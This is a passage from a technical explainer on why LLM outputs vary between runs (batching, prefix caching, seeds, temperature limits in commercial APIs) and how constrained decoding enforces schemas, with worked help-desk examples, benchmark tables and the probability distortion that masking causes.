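which is largest at $p = 0.5$. If the score of a token rises by 0.1, a probability of 0.50 increases by about 2.5 percentage points, and a probability of 0.99 by about 0.1. "Billing", at 0.46, is close to the most sensitive point.

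Lowering the temperature removes most of the variation due to sampling but makes near-ties more sensitive to rounding. The decoder divides the scores by $T$, so a temperature of 0.2 multiplies any rounding difference between them by five. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and rounding raises one of them by 0.1. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.52. At 0.2 it rises to 0.62, and under greedy decoding it rises to 1.

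Fu and colleagues found similar variation across all four models, four types of chip and model sizes from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. This suggests that one model's outputs vary more than another's mainly because it has more near-ties or writes longer answers. If a service returns token probabilities, Fu and colleagues propose using those from a single run to estimate a request's sensitivity, instead of repeating the request many times.

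The effect of batch size differed between studies. Fu and colleagues found that variation grew as the batch size rose from 2 to 16, while Yuan and colleagues, who compared sizes of 8, 16 and 32, found more variation in smaller batches. Neither result supports choosing a particular batch size to make outputs stable.

### Changes in the server's software

Software settings can affect the text far more than traffic does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), a book of serving experiments, compares FlashAttention and FlashInfer, two mathematically equivalent implementations of attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. With greedy decoding on 256 school arithmetic problems, switching between them changed 55% of the replies from Qwen3-8B when they had enough room to finish. In tests with a shorter limit, the switch changed 39% of the replies from Llama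 3.1 8B and 43% from Mistral 7B. Rerunning Qwen with the same implementation changed fewer than 1%, so ordinary variation between runs cannot explain the difference.

Prefix caching had a similar effect. When many prompts begin with the same text, such as the help desk's instructions, a server can store its calculations for that text and reuse them. In one test with a shared opening of about 3,000 tokens, caching made each request 5.4 to 8.3 times faster. It also changed 30% to 52% of the replies, depending on the model. A help desk may get a different reply depending on whether the server has recently processed a similar ticket.

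The effect of changing the batch was less clear. Verma ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B in five batch settings. In the first series, the reply in one setting diverged at the 58th token, but five later series showed no difference. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, gave 3.8 different replies on average in the same kind of test. This is weak evidence that mixture-of-experts models vary more, because the two models also differ in size and design.

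### Whether the answers change too

Verma ran three models on five sets of 200 arithmetic problems, then compared the answers to the same problems with prefix caching on and off to test whether different wording led to different answers.

| Model | Replies with changed text | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1 points |
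| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +0.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.0 points |

The net changes in accuracy were smaller than the differences between the sets of problems, so caching had no measurable effect on accuracy. But the answers to 2% to 5% of the problems changed between right and wrong. These changes do not show up in average accuracy, and they matter if a single answer decides whether a customer gets a refund. Verma reports only one comparison for the change in attention code, 90.2% against 92.6% on 256 problems, which is too little to show that one implementation is better.

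These experiments used arithmetic problems with replies of up to a few hundred tokens. Labels and short records probably change less often, but none of the experiments measured them.

### Making a server repeatable

How much to sacrifice for repeatability depends on how much of it the application needs. Verma distinguishes stable averages over many runs, stable answers to each task, and identical tokens. A help desk needs stable answers, while an engineer tracing a fault may need identical tokens.

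The simplest way to remove batch effects is to process each request alone, but this wastes most of a GPU's capacity. Batch-invariant code, which the popular open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang now offer, slows the server less. It still slows it somewhat because the fastest order of additions depends on the batch size. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large sets of requests. The mode also applies to the whole batch, so when only one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second for all of them.

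Their system, LLM-42, checks the output afterwards instead:

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it with other prompts, so the first token is always the same.
2. It generates the next tokens in the normal way, batched with other requests.
3. After a fixed number of tokens, typically 32 to 64, it recomputes them in a single pass of a fixed size, in which the order of additions is always the same.
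4. If the tokens match, it releases them to the user. Otherwise it keeps those before the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that point and continues from there.

This is efficient because mismatches are rare and recomputing known tokens is much faster than generating new ones. When one request in 11 was marked as needing a repeatable answer, the server reached 911 tokens per second. When every request needed one, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other.

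CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the batch size fixed instead of using batch-invariant code. Most standard GPU code gives a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch if the batch size doesn't change. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant code. It is less efficient on a quiet server, where most of the batch is padding. With a single active request, it was slower than batch-invariant code at batch sizes above 64. Zhao and colleagues tested repeatability on replies of at most 8 tokens, but they also compared the token probabilities at each step and proved that the method works under stated assumptions.

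*Vosti* (2026) describes a server whose developers used proof-checking software to prove that its output is repeatable. The server passed all 5,488 exact comparisons across seven models. It ran 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than vLLM's default settings and SGLang's deterministic modes.

All these guarantees hold for one model on one hardware and software setup. A new GPU or a software update can change the tokens again, so Verma recommends recording the exact versions, the attention code and the state of the cache with every result. In structured tasks, a one-token label is easier to make repeatable because it comes directly from processing the prompt. On a fixed system, processing each prompt alone with prefix caching off should be enough.

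Developers who use a commercial service cannot change any of this, but they can store each reply and return the stored copy when the same message comes in again. Identical requests then always get the same reply, including any errors it contains. Storing replies does not help when requests differ by even one word.

### What a fixed seed does

A fixed seed repeats the random draws, but sampling is repeatable only if the probabilities also stay the same. For the ticket, a draw of 0.4595 gives "billing" when that token has a probability of 0.46. If rounding lowers the probability to 0.459, the same draw gives "payment".

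The server also has to give each request its own sequence of random numbers. If requests share one sequence, a request's draws depend on how many others are in the batch. CoRun ties the sequence to the request, and SGLang computes the random numbers from the seed, independently of the batch.

Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed usually cannot remove batch effects in a commercial service. It also doesn't fix the contents of the prompt. If a support system looks up a customer's orders before calling the model, and an order has changed since the last run, the model receives a different prompt. To replay such a run, the developer has to save the search results, tool outputs and instructions as well as the seed.

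### Which models still accept a temperature

Some of the strongest commercial models no longer let developers set the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support custom temperature or top-p values and does not return token probabilities. The entries for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and the GPT-6.2 models do not mention temperature, so it is unclear whether developers can set it for these models.

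Anthropic has also restricted temperature settings in some models. According to OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and top-p, so a request for temperature zero through OpenRouter appears to work but runs at the default setting. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, the temperature must be 1 or left unset on Amazon's cloud service. Because the rules change between versions, developers should check the documentation for the exact model they use, including Google's Gemini models. They can also test the setting by sending an ambiguous request twenty times at temperature zero and twenty times at the default. If the replies vary equally, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

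At temperature 1, the main way to raise the agreement rate is to make one answer much more probable. If clearer instructions raised the probability of "billing" from 0.46 to 0.95, two runs would agree at least 90% of the time with no change to the decoder. The other option is majority voting, which needs few samples when one answer leads clearly. With "billing" at 0.95, a vote over three samples returns it more than 99% of the time.

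## How a schema is enforced while the model writes

Constrained decoding stops a model from giving invalid answers, which lowering the temperature does not do. The model itself doesn't change. At each step, a separate program, the engine, uses the schema to work out which tokens could still lead to an allowed output, and the decoder picks only from those.

### The masking loop

1. Before the model writes anything, the engine compiles the schema into a regular expression, which is a pattern that describes a set of strings, or into a grammar, which is a set of rules for building them. For the ticket, the regular expression is `billing|bug|account`, where the bar means "or".
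2. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The engine checks its current state, meaning its position in the pattern or grammar, and lists the tokens allowed there. This list is the mask.
4. The decoder sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, so the softmax gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero.
5. The softmax rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.
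6. The decoder picks a token, either greedily or by sampling.
7. The engine moves to the state that follows the new token, and the loop returns to step 2.

The loop ends when the decoder picks the end-of-reply token. The mask allows that token only when the output is complete, so the model can't stop halfway through a record.

Steps 4 and 5 amount to one formula. If $m_i$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a blocked one, the new probability is

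$$\tilde p_i = \frac{m_i\,p_i}{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}$$

For the ticket about the frozen payment page, the allowed labels have probabilities of 0.46, 0.14 and 0.04, which add up to 0.64. Dividing each by 0.64 gives:

| Token | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| "billing" | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| "payment" | 0.30 | 0 |
| "bug" | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| "Billing" | 0.06 | 0 |
| "account" | 0.04 | 0.06 |

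With the mask, the chance that two runs agree rises from 0.33 to 0.57, because they can no longer differ by choosing invalid labels, though they can still differ by choosing "bug" or "account". Also lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of agreement to 0.83, compared with 0.50 at that temperature without the mask.

The mask keeps the ratios between the allowed tokens, so "billing" is still about 3.3 times as probable as "bug". If the help desk files tickets by cause and the right answer is "bug", the mask raises the probability of both "bug" and the wrong answer, "billing".

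The decoder has to apply the mask before top-p sampling. If "payment" had a probability of 0.46 and top-p sampling at 0.4 ran first, "payment" would be the only token left. The mask would then block it, leaving no token to choose.

For a record, the allowed tokens change at every step. If the ticket schema asks for a record with one field, "category", the loop runs roughly like this, ignoring optional spaces:

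| Text so far | Examples of allowed tokens | Examples of blocked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` and `{"` | `Sure` and a code fence |
| `{"cat` | `egory` and `eg` | `{` and `alog` |
| `{"category":"` | `billing`, `bill` and `bug` | `payment` and `Billing` |
| `{"category":"bill` | `ing` and `i` | `s` and `"` |
| `{"category":"billing"}` | the end token | everything else |

### Finite-state machines

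The engine needs a quick way to find which tokens can follow the text so far. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) uses a finite-state machine, a standard way of checking text against a regular expression. It has five parts: a finite set of states $Q$, an alphabet $\Sigma$, a rule $\delta$ that gives the next state for each state and character, a start state $q_0$, and a set of accepting states $F$ where the text may end.

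A simple machine for the three ticket labels has 17 states, one for each string that begins a label, including the empty string. After "b", the next character can be "i" or "u", since both "billing" and "bug" are still possible. After "bi", it can only be "l".

A token may contain several characters, so the engine runs the state machine through it one character at a time. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and dead otherwise. The mask allows a token if it leads to a live state. At the start, "bill" is allowed because "ing" can complete the label "billing", and "ba" is blocked because no label begins with those letters.

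Willard and Louf give an example with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask blocks only "A". If the model writes ".2", the number already has its decimal point, so the mask also blocks "." and ".2", leaving "42" and "1". If the model writes "1" instead, a decimal point can still follow, so the mask doesn't change.

Checking every token at every step is slow. The engine can instead check the whole vocabulary against every state once, before generation, and store the allowed tokens for each state as a mask. With 17 states and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that takes about 2.2 million short checks. During generation, the engine only looks up the mask for the current state, and the lookup time doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary.

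A pattern guarantees only the form of the answer. Willard and Louf asked GPT-2 what year Noam Chomsky was born and used a pattern that allowed only "19" followed by two digits. Without the pattern, the model wrote a rambling sentence that gave the year as about 1895. With it, the model answered 1952, which fits the pattern but is wrong. Chomsky was born in 1928.

### Why nesting needs a stack

A finite-state machine cannot check text that can nest without limit. Suppose a schema allows lists inside lists. After the model has written three opening brackets, the engine has to track that three closing brackets are due. If the machine has 100 states and the depth can exceed 100, at least two depths must share a state. The machine then allows the same endings for both, although each needs a different number of closing brackets.

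A context-free grammar can describe this kind of nesting because its rules can refer to themselves. For example, one rule could define a value as a string or a list, and another could define a list as an opening bracket, some values and a closing bracket. To follow such a grammar, the engine uses a pushdown automaton, which is a finite-state machine with a stack that records the rules it hasn't finished. The automaton adds an entry when it enters a list inside another list. When the inner list closes, it removes that entry and returns to the rule recorded there.

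OpenAI's service compiles schemas into context-free grammars because no finite-state machine can fully express a schema that refers to itself. OpenAI gives the example of a web page made of parts that can contain other parts, such as a form with sections that hold fields and buttons, so the schema for a part has to refer to itself.

If the schema fixes the nesting depth, a finite-state machine is enough, although it may need many states. Outlines, the engine based on Willard and Louf's work, converts JSON schemas into regular expressions. The help desk's record has no nesting, so either kind of engine can handle it.

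### Tokens that cross boundaries

A grammar is made up of units such as strings, commas and brackets, but tokens often don't line up with them. One token may contain both the quotation mark that ends a string and the comma after it. Willard and Louf give a Python example in which, after "def f", the token "oo(" completes the function name "foo" and opens its list of arguments. An engine that treated "f" as a finished name would wrongly block this token. Some characters take several bytes, so a token may contain only part of a character.

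These tokens also make it harder to prepare masks in advance. For example, the token `"]` closes a string and then a list, so it is allowed when the string is directly inside a list but not when it is directly inside a record. The engine has to check the stack to determine which case applies. Since a stack can grow without limit, no engine can store a mask for every possible stack.

*XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) reduces the checking needed while the model writes by splitting the vocabulary. For most tokens, the top of the stack is enough to decide whether they are allowed, so the engine checks them in advance and stores the results. Inside a string, for example, an ordinary word is always allowed. Only tokens that finish the current rule and continue beyond it need the full stack. With a JSON grammar and the 128,000-token vocabulary of Llama 3.1, that left 1,134 tokens to check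 while the model writes.

The engine then rules out most of the remaining tokens by working out in advance what can follow each rule. Only a comma, a colon, a closing bracket or a space can follow a JSON string, so a token with a closing quotation mark followed by letters is never allowed. This cut the number of remaining tokens from 1,134 to 120.

Storing a full mask for every state would take a lot of memory, but most masks either allow or block nearly every token. For example, nearly every token is allowed inside a string, and nearly every token is blocked where a colon has to come next. XGrammar stores either the allowed tokens or the blocked ones, whichever list is shorter, which reduced the memory for the JSON grammar from 160 MB to 0.46 MB.

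### What enforcement costs in speed

Dong and colleagues measured how long their engine took to produce each mask as they added these improvements. Checking the whole vocabulary with a plain pushdown automaton took 65.8 milliseconds per token, about ten times as long as a GPU takes to generate a token with an 8-billion-parameter model. With all the improvements, each mask took 0.018 milliseconds. Storing masks in advance accounted for most of the gain.

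The mask depends only on the tokens already written, so the engine can compute it on the CPU while the GPU computes the scores. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B on one server, enforcing a JSON schema raised the time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds for a single request, and from 9.0 to 9.2 milliseconds for a batch of 16.

An independent test found a larger cost. Verma measured throughput with and without a JSON constraint on vLLM, repeating each test five times:

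| Model | Batch size | Tokens per second, unconstrained | Tokens per second, constrained | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 1,155 | 908 | 1.27 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 1,121 | 1,063 | 1.05 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 4,387 | 3,685 | 1.19 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,460 | 4,156 | 1.07 times |

Verma had predicted that the constraint would at least halve the speed, as it often did in older engines. It didn't, probably because the engine now computes the mask while the model computes the scores, but Verma measured only throughput and did not test this explanation.

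Enforcement can make generation faster. After `{"cat`, the ticket schema leaves only one way to finish the key, so an engine can append the rest without running the model for each token, as the open-source engine Guidance does. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared engines on Llama 3.1 8B, one request at a time. On schemas for function calls, the median time per token was 15.4 milliseconds without a constraint, 6.4 with Guidance, and about 30 with either Outlines or the engine built into llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. Outlines also needed about 3.5 seconds to compile a typical function-call schema, and 8 seconds for medium-sized schemas from GitHub.

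The results of these comparisons depend on who ran them. Dong and colleagues, who built XGrammar, found it the fastest engine in their tests. Geng and colleagues, who publish their benchmark through the Guidance project, found Guidance faster than XGrammar, at 36 to 44 milliseconds per token against 65 to 67. Skipping forced tokens saves time only when the schema determines much of the text, so it doesn't help with a one-token label.

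### JSON mode, schema enforcement and strict tool calls

Commercial services offer three kinds of enforcement under similar names, and they guarantee different things.

JSON mode guarantees only that the reply is valid JSON. For the ticket, `{"team": "payment"}` would pass, although the key and the label are both wrong. OpenAI warns that in its JSON mode, the model may write blank space until it reaches the length limit if nothing in the conversation asks for JSON. To prevent this, the service returns an error if the word "JSON" doesn't appear in the conversation.

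Schema enforcement, which OpenAI and Anthropic both call structured outputs, also fixes the keys, the types and the allowed values. With the help desk's schema, the reply must contain "category" and one of the three labels.

Strict tool calls apply the same method to requests the model sends to other programs. A developer turns them on by setting "strict" to true in the tool's definition. In Anthropic's example, a booking tool takes a whole number of passengers. Strict mode ensures that the program receives the number 2, where the model might otherwise send "two" or "2" as text. It also guarantees that the tool's name is on the list of available tools. This rules out the invented names that Qi and colleagues found, but the model can still call the wrong tool from the list.

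Strict mode is not the default for OpenAI's tools. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, gave several reasons, including that the service takes time to compile a new schema and that strict mode does not support some schema features.

Enforcement applies to the answer, not to any reasoning before it. Anthropic resets the grammar for the final reply, so Claude can think in ordinary prose and then write the record. The service also adds instructions about the expected format to the prompt, which changes the model's scores before the mask applies. Differences between replies with and without structured outputs may therefore come from the prompt as well as the mask.

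### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept

No provider supports all of JSON Schema. Both OpenAI and Anthropic return an error if a schema uses a feature they don't support, and both require objects to forbid keys that the schema doesn't list. Otherwise their rules differ:

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Schemas that refer to themselves | Supported | Rejected |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | Supported | Rejected |
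| Length of lists | Minimum and maximum | Minimum of 0 or 1 only |
| Optional fields | None; the developer allows null instead | Up to 24 per request |
| Fields with several possible types | Allowed | Up to 16 per request |
| Main size limits | 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 listed values | 20 strict tools, 180 seconds to compile |

OpenAI's guide lists fewer features for fine-tuned models, which don't support number ranges or list lengths.

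These differences make it hard to use one schema with both services. OpenAI requires every field to be present, so a developer who wants an optional due date declares it as "text or null". Anthropic counts each such field towards its limit of 16 fields with more than one type. A schema with 20 of them would work with OpenAI but fail with Anthropic, which would accept the same fields if they were declared optional.

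Some restrictions have simple workarounds. Anthropic rejects a schema that sets a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 4 for the number of hotel guests, but listing 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the allowed values has the same effect, and Anthropic's own hotel search example does this. Listing every value isn't practical for wide ranges, such as prices.

Anthropic's limits mostly exist to keep the compiled grammar small. According to its guide, each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar's set of states. The service stores a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, and compiles it again if the schema's structure or the set of tools changes. Compilation therefore delays only the first request from a help desk that uses the same three labels all day, but every request from a system that builds a new schema each time. OpenAI reported in 2024 that a typical new schema took under 10 seconds to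 process and a complex one up to a minute.

Anthropic's schema enforcement doesn't guarantee the capitalization of listed values. The wrong letter is usually the first in a word after a space. If the schema allows "Billing dispute", the reply may be "Billing Dispute", without an error message. Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when comparing values. The help desk's labels are less likely to be affected because each is a single word.

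OpenAI's models write keys in the order the schema lists them, while Claude writes required fields first and optional ones after. If a schema lists an optional "reason" before a required "category", Claude picks the category before it writes the reason, so the reason can't influence the choice. Making both fields required restores the schema's order.

Google's rules are less clear. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for JSON Schema in all the Gemini models it still maintains, and the examples in its current guide, *Structured outputs*, include lists of allowed values and choices between two kinds of record. Google warns that the service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas. The developer forum post *Please document allowed schema complexity* complains that the warning gives no threshold, so developers must find the limit by trial and error.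 *Known Limitations*, from the community package ai-sdk-provider-gemini-cli, describes an error for schemas that produce too many states, which suggests that Gemini's limit also depends on the size of the compiled schema.

Schema Gateway, which sells tools for this problem, warns in its *Gemini structured output guide* that Gemini can ignore unsupported parts of a schema instead of rejecting them. If that is right, a limit of four guests per booking could have no effect, and the developer would get no warning. A developer can test this by setting the limit and asking for a booking for five.

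### How many real schemas the engines cover

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from public code on GitHub and the settings of widely used software. They distinguish between the schemas an engine accepts (declared coverage), those for which it produced a valid output in their tests (empirical coverage), and those it enforces exactly (true coverage). Nobody can measure true coverage by testing, because most schemas allow infinitely many outputs.

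The open-source engines ran with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, under greedy decoding. The researchers counted a schema as a failure if compiling it or generating the output took more than 40 seconds. The table gives empirical coverage for four of the sets, with GitHub schemas grouped by the number of fields:

| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
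|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model only) | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | under 1% | under 1% |

All the engines did well on function calls, which usually have short and simple schemas. On large schemas, even the best engine failed more often than it succeeded. Outlines timed out on many schemas because some features took it between 40 seconds and 10 minutes to process.

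OpenAI and Gemini used their own models, so their rows aren't directly comparable with the rest. OpenAI accepted few of the GitHub schemas, but 92% to 100% of the outputs were valid for those it did accept. Its low coverage probably comes largely from its rules about required fields and extra keys, which people who wrote schemas for other purposes had no reason to follow. The figures date from January 2025, and Google has widened its support since then.

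An engine that accepts a schema may still enforce it incorrectly. It is over-constrained if it blocks outputs that the schema allows, possibly including the right answer, and under-constrained if it lets through outputs that the schema forbids. Geng and colleagues looked for both faults with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. Outlines failed to compile schemas in 42 categories and was under-constrained in 8. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in only 3 but was under-constrained in 38. Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 and was under-constrained in 1.

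Under-constraining, where the engine allows outputs that the schema forbids, can go unnoticed because the model often writes a valid output anyway. For example, an engine that ignores a schema's limit on hotel guests will seem to work until a customer asks for more guests than the limit allows. An engine that rejects a schema it can't fully enforce is less convenient, but the developer finds out about the problem before any customer does.

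### Validating and retrying instead

Given these gaps, a developer might do better to leave the model unconstrained, validate its output and retry when validation fails. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, NeurIPS 2025) compared this approach with enforcement on 9,558 schemas. Some popular implementations of enforcement covered as few as 50% of them, while validating and retrying covered about 95% and typically took 1 to 3 seconds longer per schema.

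The researchers tested two commercial models, with up to five retries. In one version, each retry started from scratch. In the other, the model also received the validator's error messages:

| Model | Method | Valid on first attempt | Valid in the end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Schema enforcement | 50.2% | 50.2% | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 nano | Retry from scratch | 86% | 94% | 4.1 s |
| GPT-5 nano | Retry with error messages | 86% | 94% | 3.6 s |
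| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Schema enforcement | 77.9% | 77.9% | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Retry from scratch | 91% | 97% | 3.2 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Retry with error messages | 91% | 98% | 3.1 s |

Both models did better unconstrained on the first attempt than with enforcement, mainly because a schema the service can't handle counts as a failure for enforcement, while the unconstrained model can still produce an output. Error messages helped most on hard schemas. On GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields, they raised the final share of valid outputs from 91.7% to 95.5% for GPT-5 nano and from 87.9% to 94.2% for Gemini.

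The gap between the two approaches depends heavily on the type of schema. For GPT-5 nano, enforcement covered 97.0% of the function-call schemas and retrying covered 98.8%. For the largest GitHub schemas, with more than 500 fields, enforcement covered 9.5% and retrying covered 92.1%.

Lee and colleagues argue that part of the gap is theoretical, because context-free grammars can't express some JSON Schema rules, such as one that makes a field depend on the value of another. They also include limits on numbers, which seems too strong, since OpenAI enforces such limits and a grammar can spell out a fixed range. Other failures come from the engines, which may mishandle tokens that cross boundaries, produce too many states, or support only some of the features a grammar could express.

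The benchmark counts each schema once, however often anyone uses it, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that enforcement fails on half of all requests. It also takes schemas as other people wrote them, whereas a developer who designs a schema for a particular service can read its rules, see the error and rewrite the schema before launch. The study tested only JSON, which is common in models' training data. Lee and colleagues note that enforcement may still be the better choice for unfamiliar formats, or when there is no time for a second attempt.

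For the help desk's three labels, enforcement is the simpler choice. All three providers can handle a schema this small, and the mask gets a valid label in one request, while retrying at temperature 1 takes 1.6 requests on average. Both methods give the same final probabilities, because retrying until the label is valid also divides 0.46 by 0.64. This holds for one-token answers, but the two methods can give different results for longer ones.

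For complicated schemas, developers can combine the methods by enforcing a simplified schema and then checking the reply against the full one. Anthropic's Python library does this by changing a schema to fit what the service supports, sending the changed version, and validating the reply against the original. For a refund record, the service would enforce the keys and types, and the library would catch an amount above the limit. The developer still has to decide how to handle that record, for example by retrying with the error message or passing it to a person.

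## What masking does to the model's probabilities

Masking and retrying give the same probabilities for one-token labels but can give very different ones for longer answers. This is because masking rescales the probabilities at every token, while retrying in effect rescales them once, over whole answers.

Suppose the help desk's payments team sorts messages into "refund request" and "fraud". A customer writes, "Someone phoned to offer me a refund and then emptied my card." The model's first token is "refund" with probability 0.6 or "fraud" with probability 0.4. After "refund", the model gives " request" a probability of 0.05 and " scam" 0.95. "Refund scam" is a sensible label, but the schema doesn't allow it. After "fraud", the reply ends with probability 0.9 and otherwise continues, for example to "fraud report". After "refund request", it always ends.

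At the first step, the mask blocks nothing, since both tokens can start an allowed label. The decoder therefore picks "refund" 60% of the time. Only " request" can follow, so the mask raises its probability from 0.05 to 1.

Retrying keeps only complete valid replies. The model writes "refund request" with probability $0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$ and "fraud" with probability $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. These sum to 0.39, so the probabilities after retrying are $0.03 / 0.39$, or about 0.08, for "refund request" and $0.36 / 0.39$, or about 0.92, for "fraud".

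| Reply | No constraint | Masking | Retrying until valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refund request" | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| "fraud" | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Anything else | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding with the mask labels this message "refund request" every time, although the model gives that label a probability of only 0.03. A majority vote over masked samples usually returns it too. Masking also makes sampled labels less repeatable. Two masked runs agree 52% of the time, compared with 86% for two runs with retries.

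### The two formulas

Let $P(y)$ be the model's own probability of writing the complete output $y$. The conditional distribution divides the probability of every allowed output by the same total:

$$Q(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\sum_{y'\ \text{allowed}} P(y')}$$

The masked distribution divides at each step by $Z_t$, the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows there:

$$M(y) = \prod_t \frac{P(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{Z_t(y)} = \frac{P(y)}{\prod_t Z_t(y)}$$

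Here $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. The product of the $Z_t$ is 0.05 for "refund request" and 0.9 for "fraud", so masking multiplies the probability of "refund request" by 20 and that of "fraud" by about 1.1.

The two distributions agree when the product is the same for every allowed output. That holds for one-token labels if the software stops after one token, because all the labels share a single $Z$. The fixed parts of a record don't cause distortion either. For example, every output of the ticket schema begins with the same bracket and key, so those steps contribute the same factors to every output and cancel. Distortion occurs when allowed outputs branch and the model puts much less probability on valid continuations in one branch than in another.

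### The chance of a valid finish

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, worked out what a decoder would have to do to sample from the conditional distribution one token at a time. It would multiply the probability of each candidate token by $c$, the chance that the model, left unconstrained from that point, would finish with a valid output:

$$Q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto P(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \times c(y_{\le t})$$

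In the example, $c$ is 0.05 after "refund" and 0.9 after "fraud". The weights are 0.03 and 0.36, which give probabilities of 8% and 92%. Masking replaces $c$ with 1 whenever a valid finish is possible, however unlikely. XGrammar and Outlines both do this, according to *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026), which constructs nested-bracket grammars where the true value of $c$ is as low as one in a million.

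Computing $c$ exactly would mean adding up the model's probabilities for every possible continuation, which is impractical for long outputs. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* proposes looking one token ahead. For each candidate, the engine lists the tokens that could follow it and adds up their probabilities. To avoid running the model again for each candidate, it uses the probabilities the model already computed for the current position, so the estimate is rough. The engine must also scan the vocabulary once per candidate.

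*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each of the 32 strings has probability 1/32. The grammar allows 17 of them, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Conditioning the model's distribution on the grammar gives each allowed string probability 1/17. Masking gives 00000 probability 1/2 and each of the other allowed strings 1/32, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then forces four more zeros.

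Park and colleagues had tried almost the same grammar on a real model, Mixtral 8x7B, with a prompt asking for a binary string that ends in 1. Without the mask, the model followed the instruction about 90% of the time. With the mask, it did so only 30% of the time, because it often had to output 00000.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) gives a more everyday example. A programmer needs a function that computes the rank of a matrix, and the schema is the list of functions in version 2 of the PyTorch library. Without masking, the model gives the old name, "matrix_rank", a probability of 57.44%, the current name, "linalg.matrix_rank", 19.21%, and an unrelated function, "matrix_power", 0.20%. The mask allows the token "matrix" because several valid names begin with it. After "matrix_", the model gives "rank" a probability of 99.59%, but the mask blocks it, leaving "power" as the most likely token.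 Masking therefore raises the probability of "matrix_power" to 57.70%, nearly 290 times its original value.

### How far the masked distribution moves

Researchers usually measure the distortion with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Because $M(y)/P(y)$ is one over the product of the $Z_t$, the divergence of the masked distribution from the model's own is

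$$D(M \,\|\, P) = \sum_y M(y) \ln\frac{M(y)}{P(y)} = \sum_y M(y) \sum_t \ln\frac{1}{Z_t(y)}$$

For the fraud message this is $0.6 \ln 20 + 0.4 \ln 1.11 \approx 1.84$. For the conditional distribution it is $\ln(1/0.39) \approx 0.94$, the smallest possible value for any distribution over the two allowed labels.

*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) proves that at each single step, masking gives the allowed next-token distribution closest to the model's own. Making the closest choice at every step does not produce the closest distribution over whole outputs. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the sum of the per-step distances the "projection tax". It is large when the allowed tokens have little probability at many steps, and clear prompts reduce it. If the prompt made " request" or the end of the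 reply nearly certain wherever the schema requires them, every $Z_t$ would be close to 1 and the two distributions would be nearly the same.

*Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) finds the same kind of distortion in diffusion language models, which start from blanks and fill them in over several passes rather than writing from left to right. The distortion occurs even when the sampler handles the constraint exactly in each pass.

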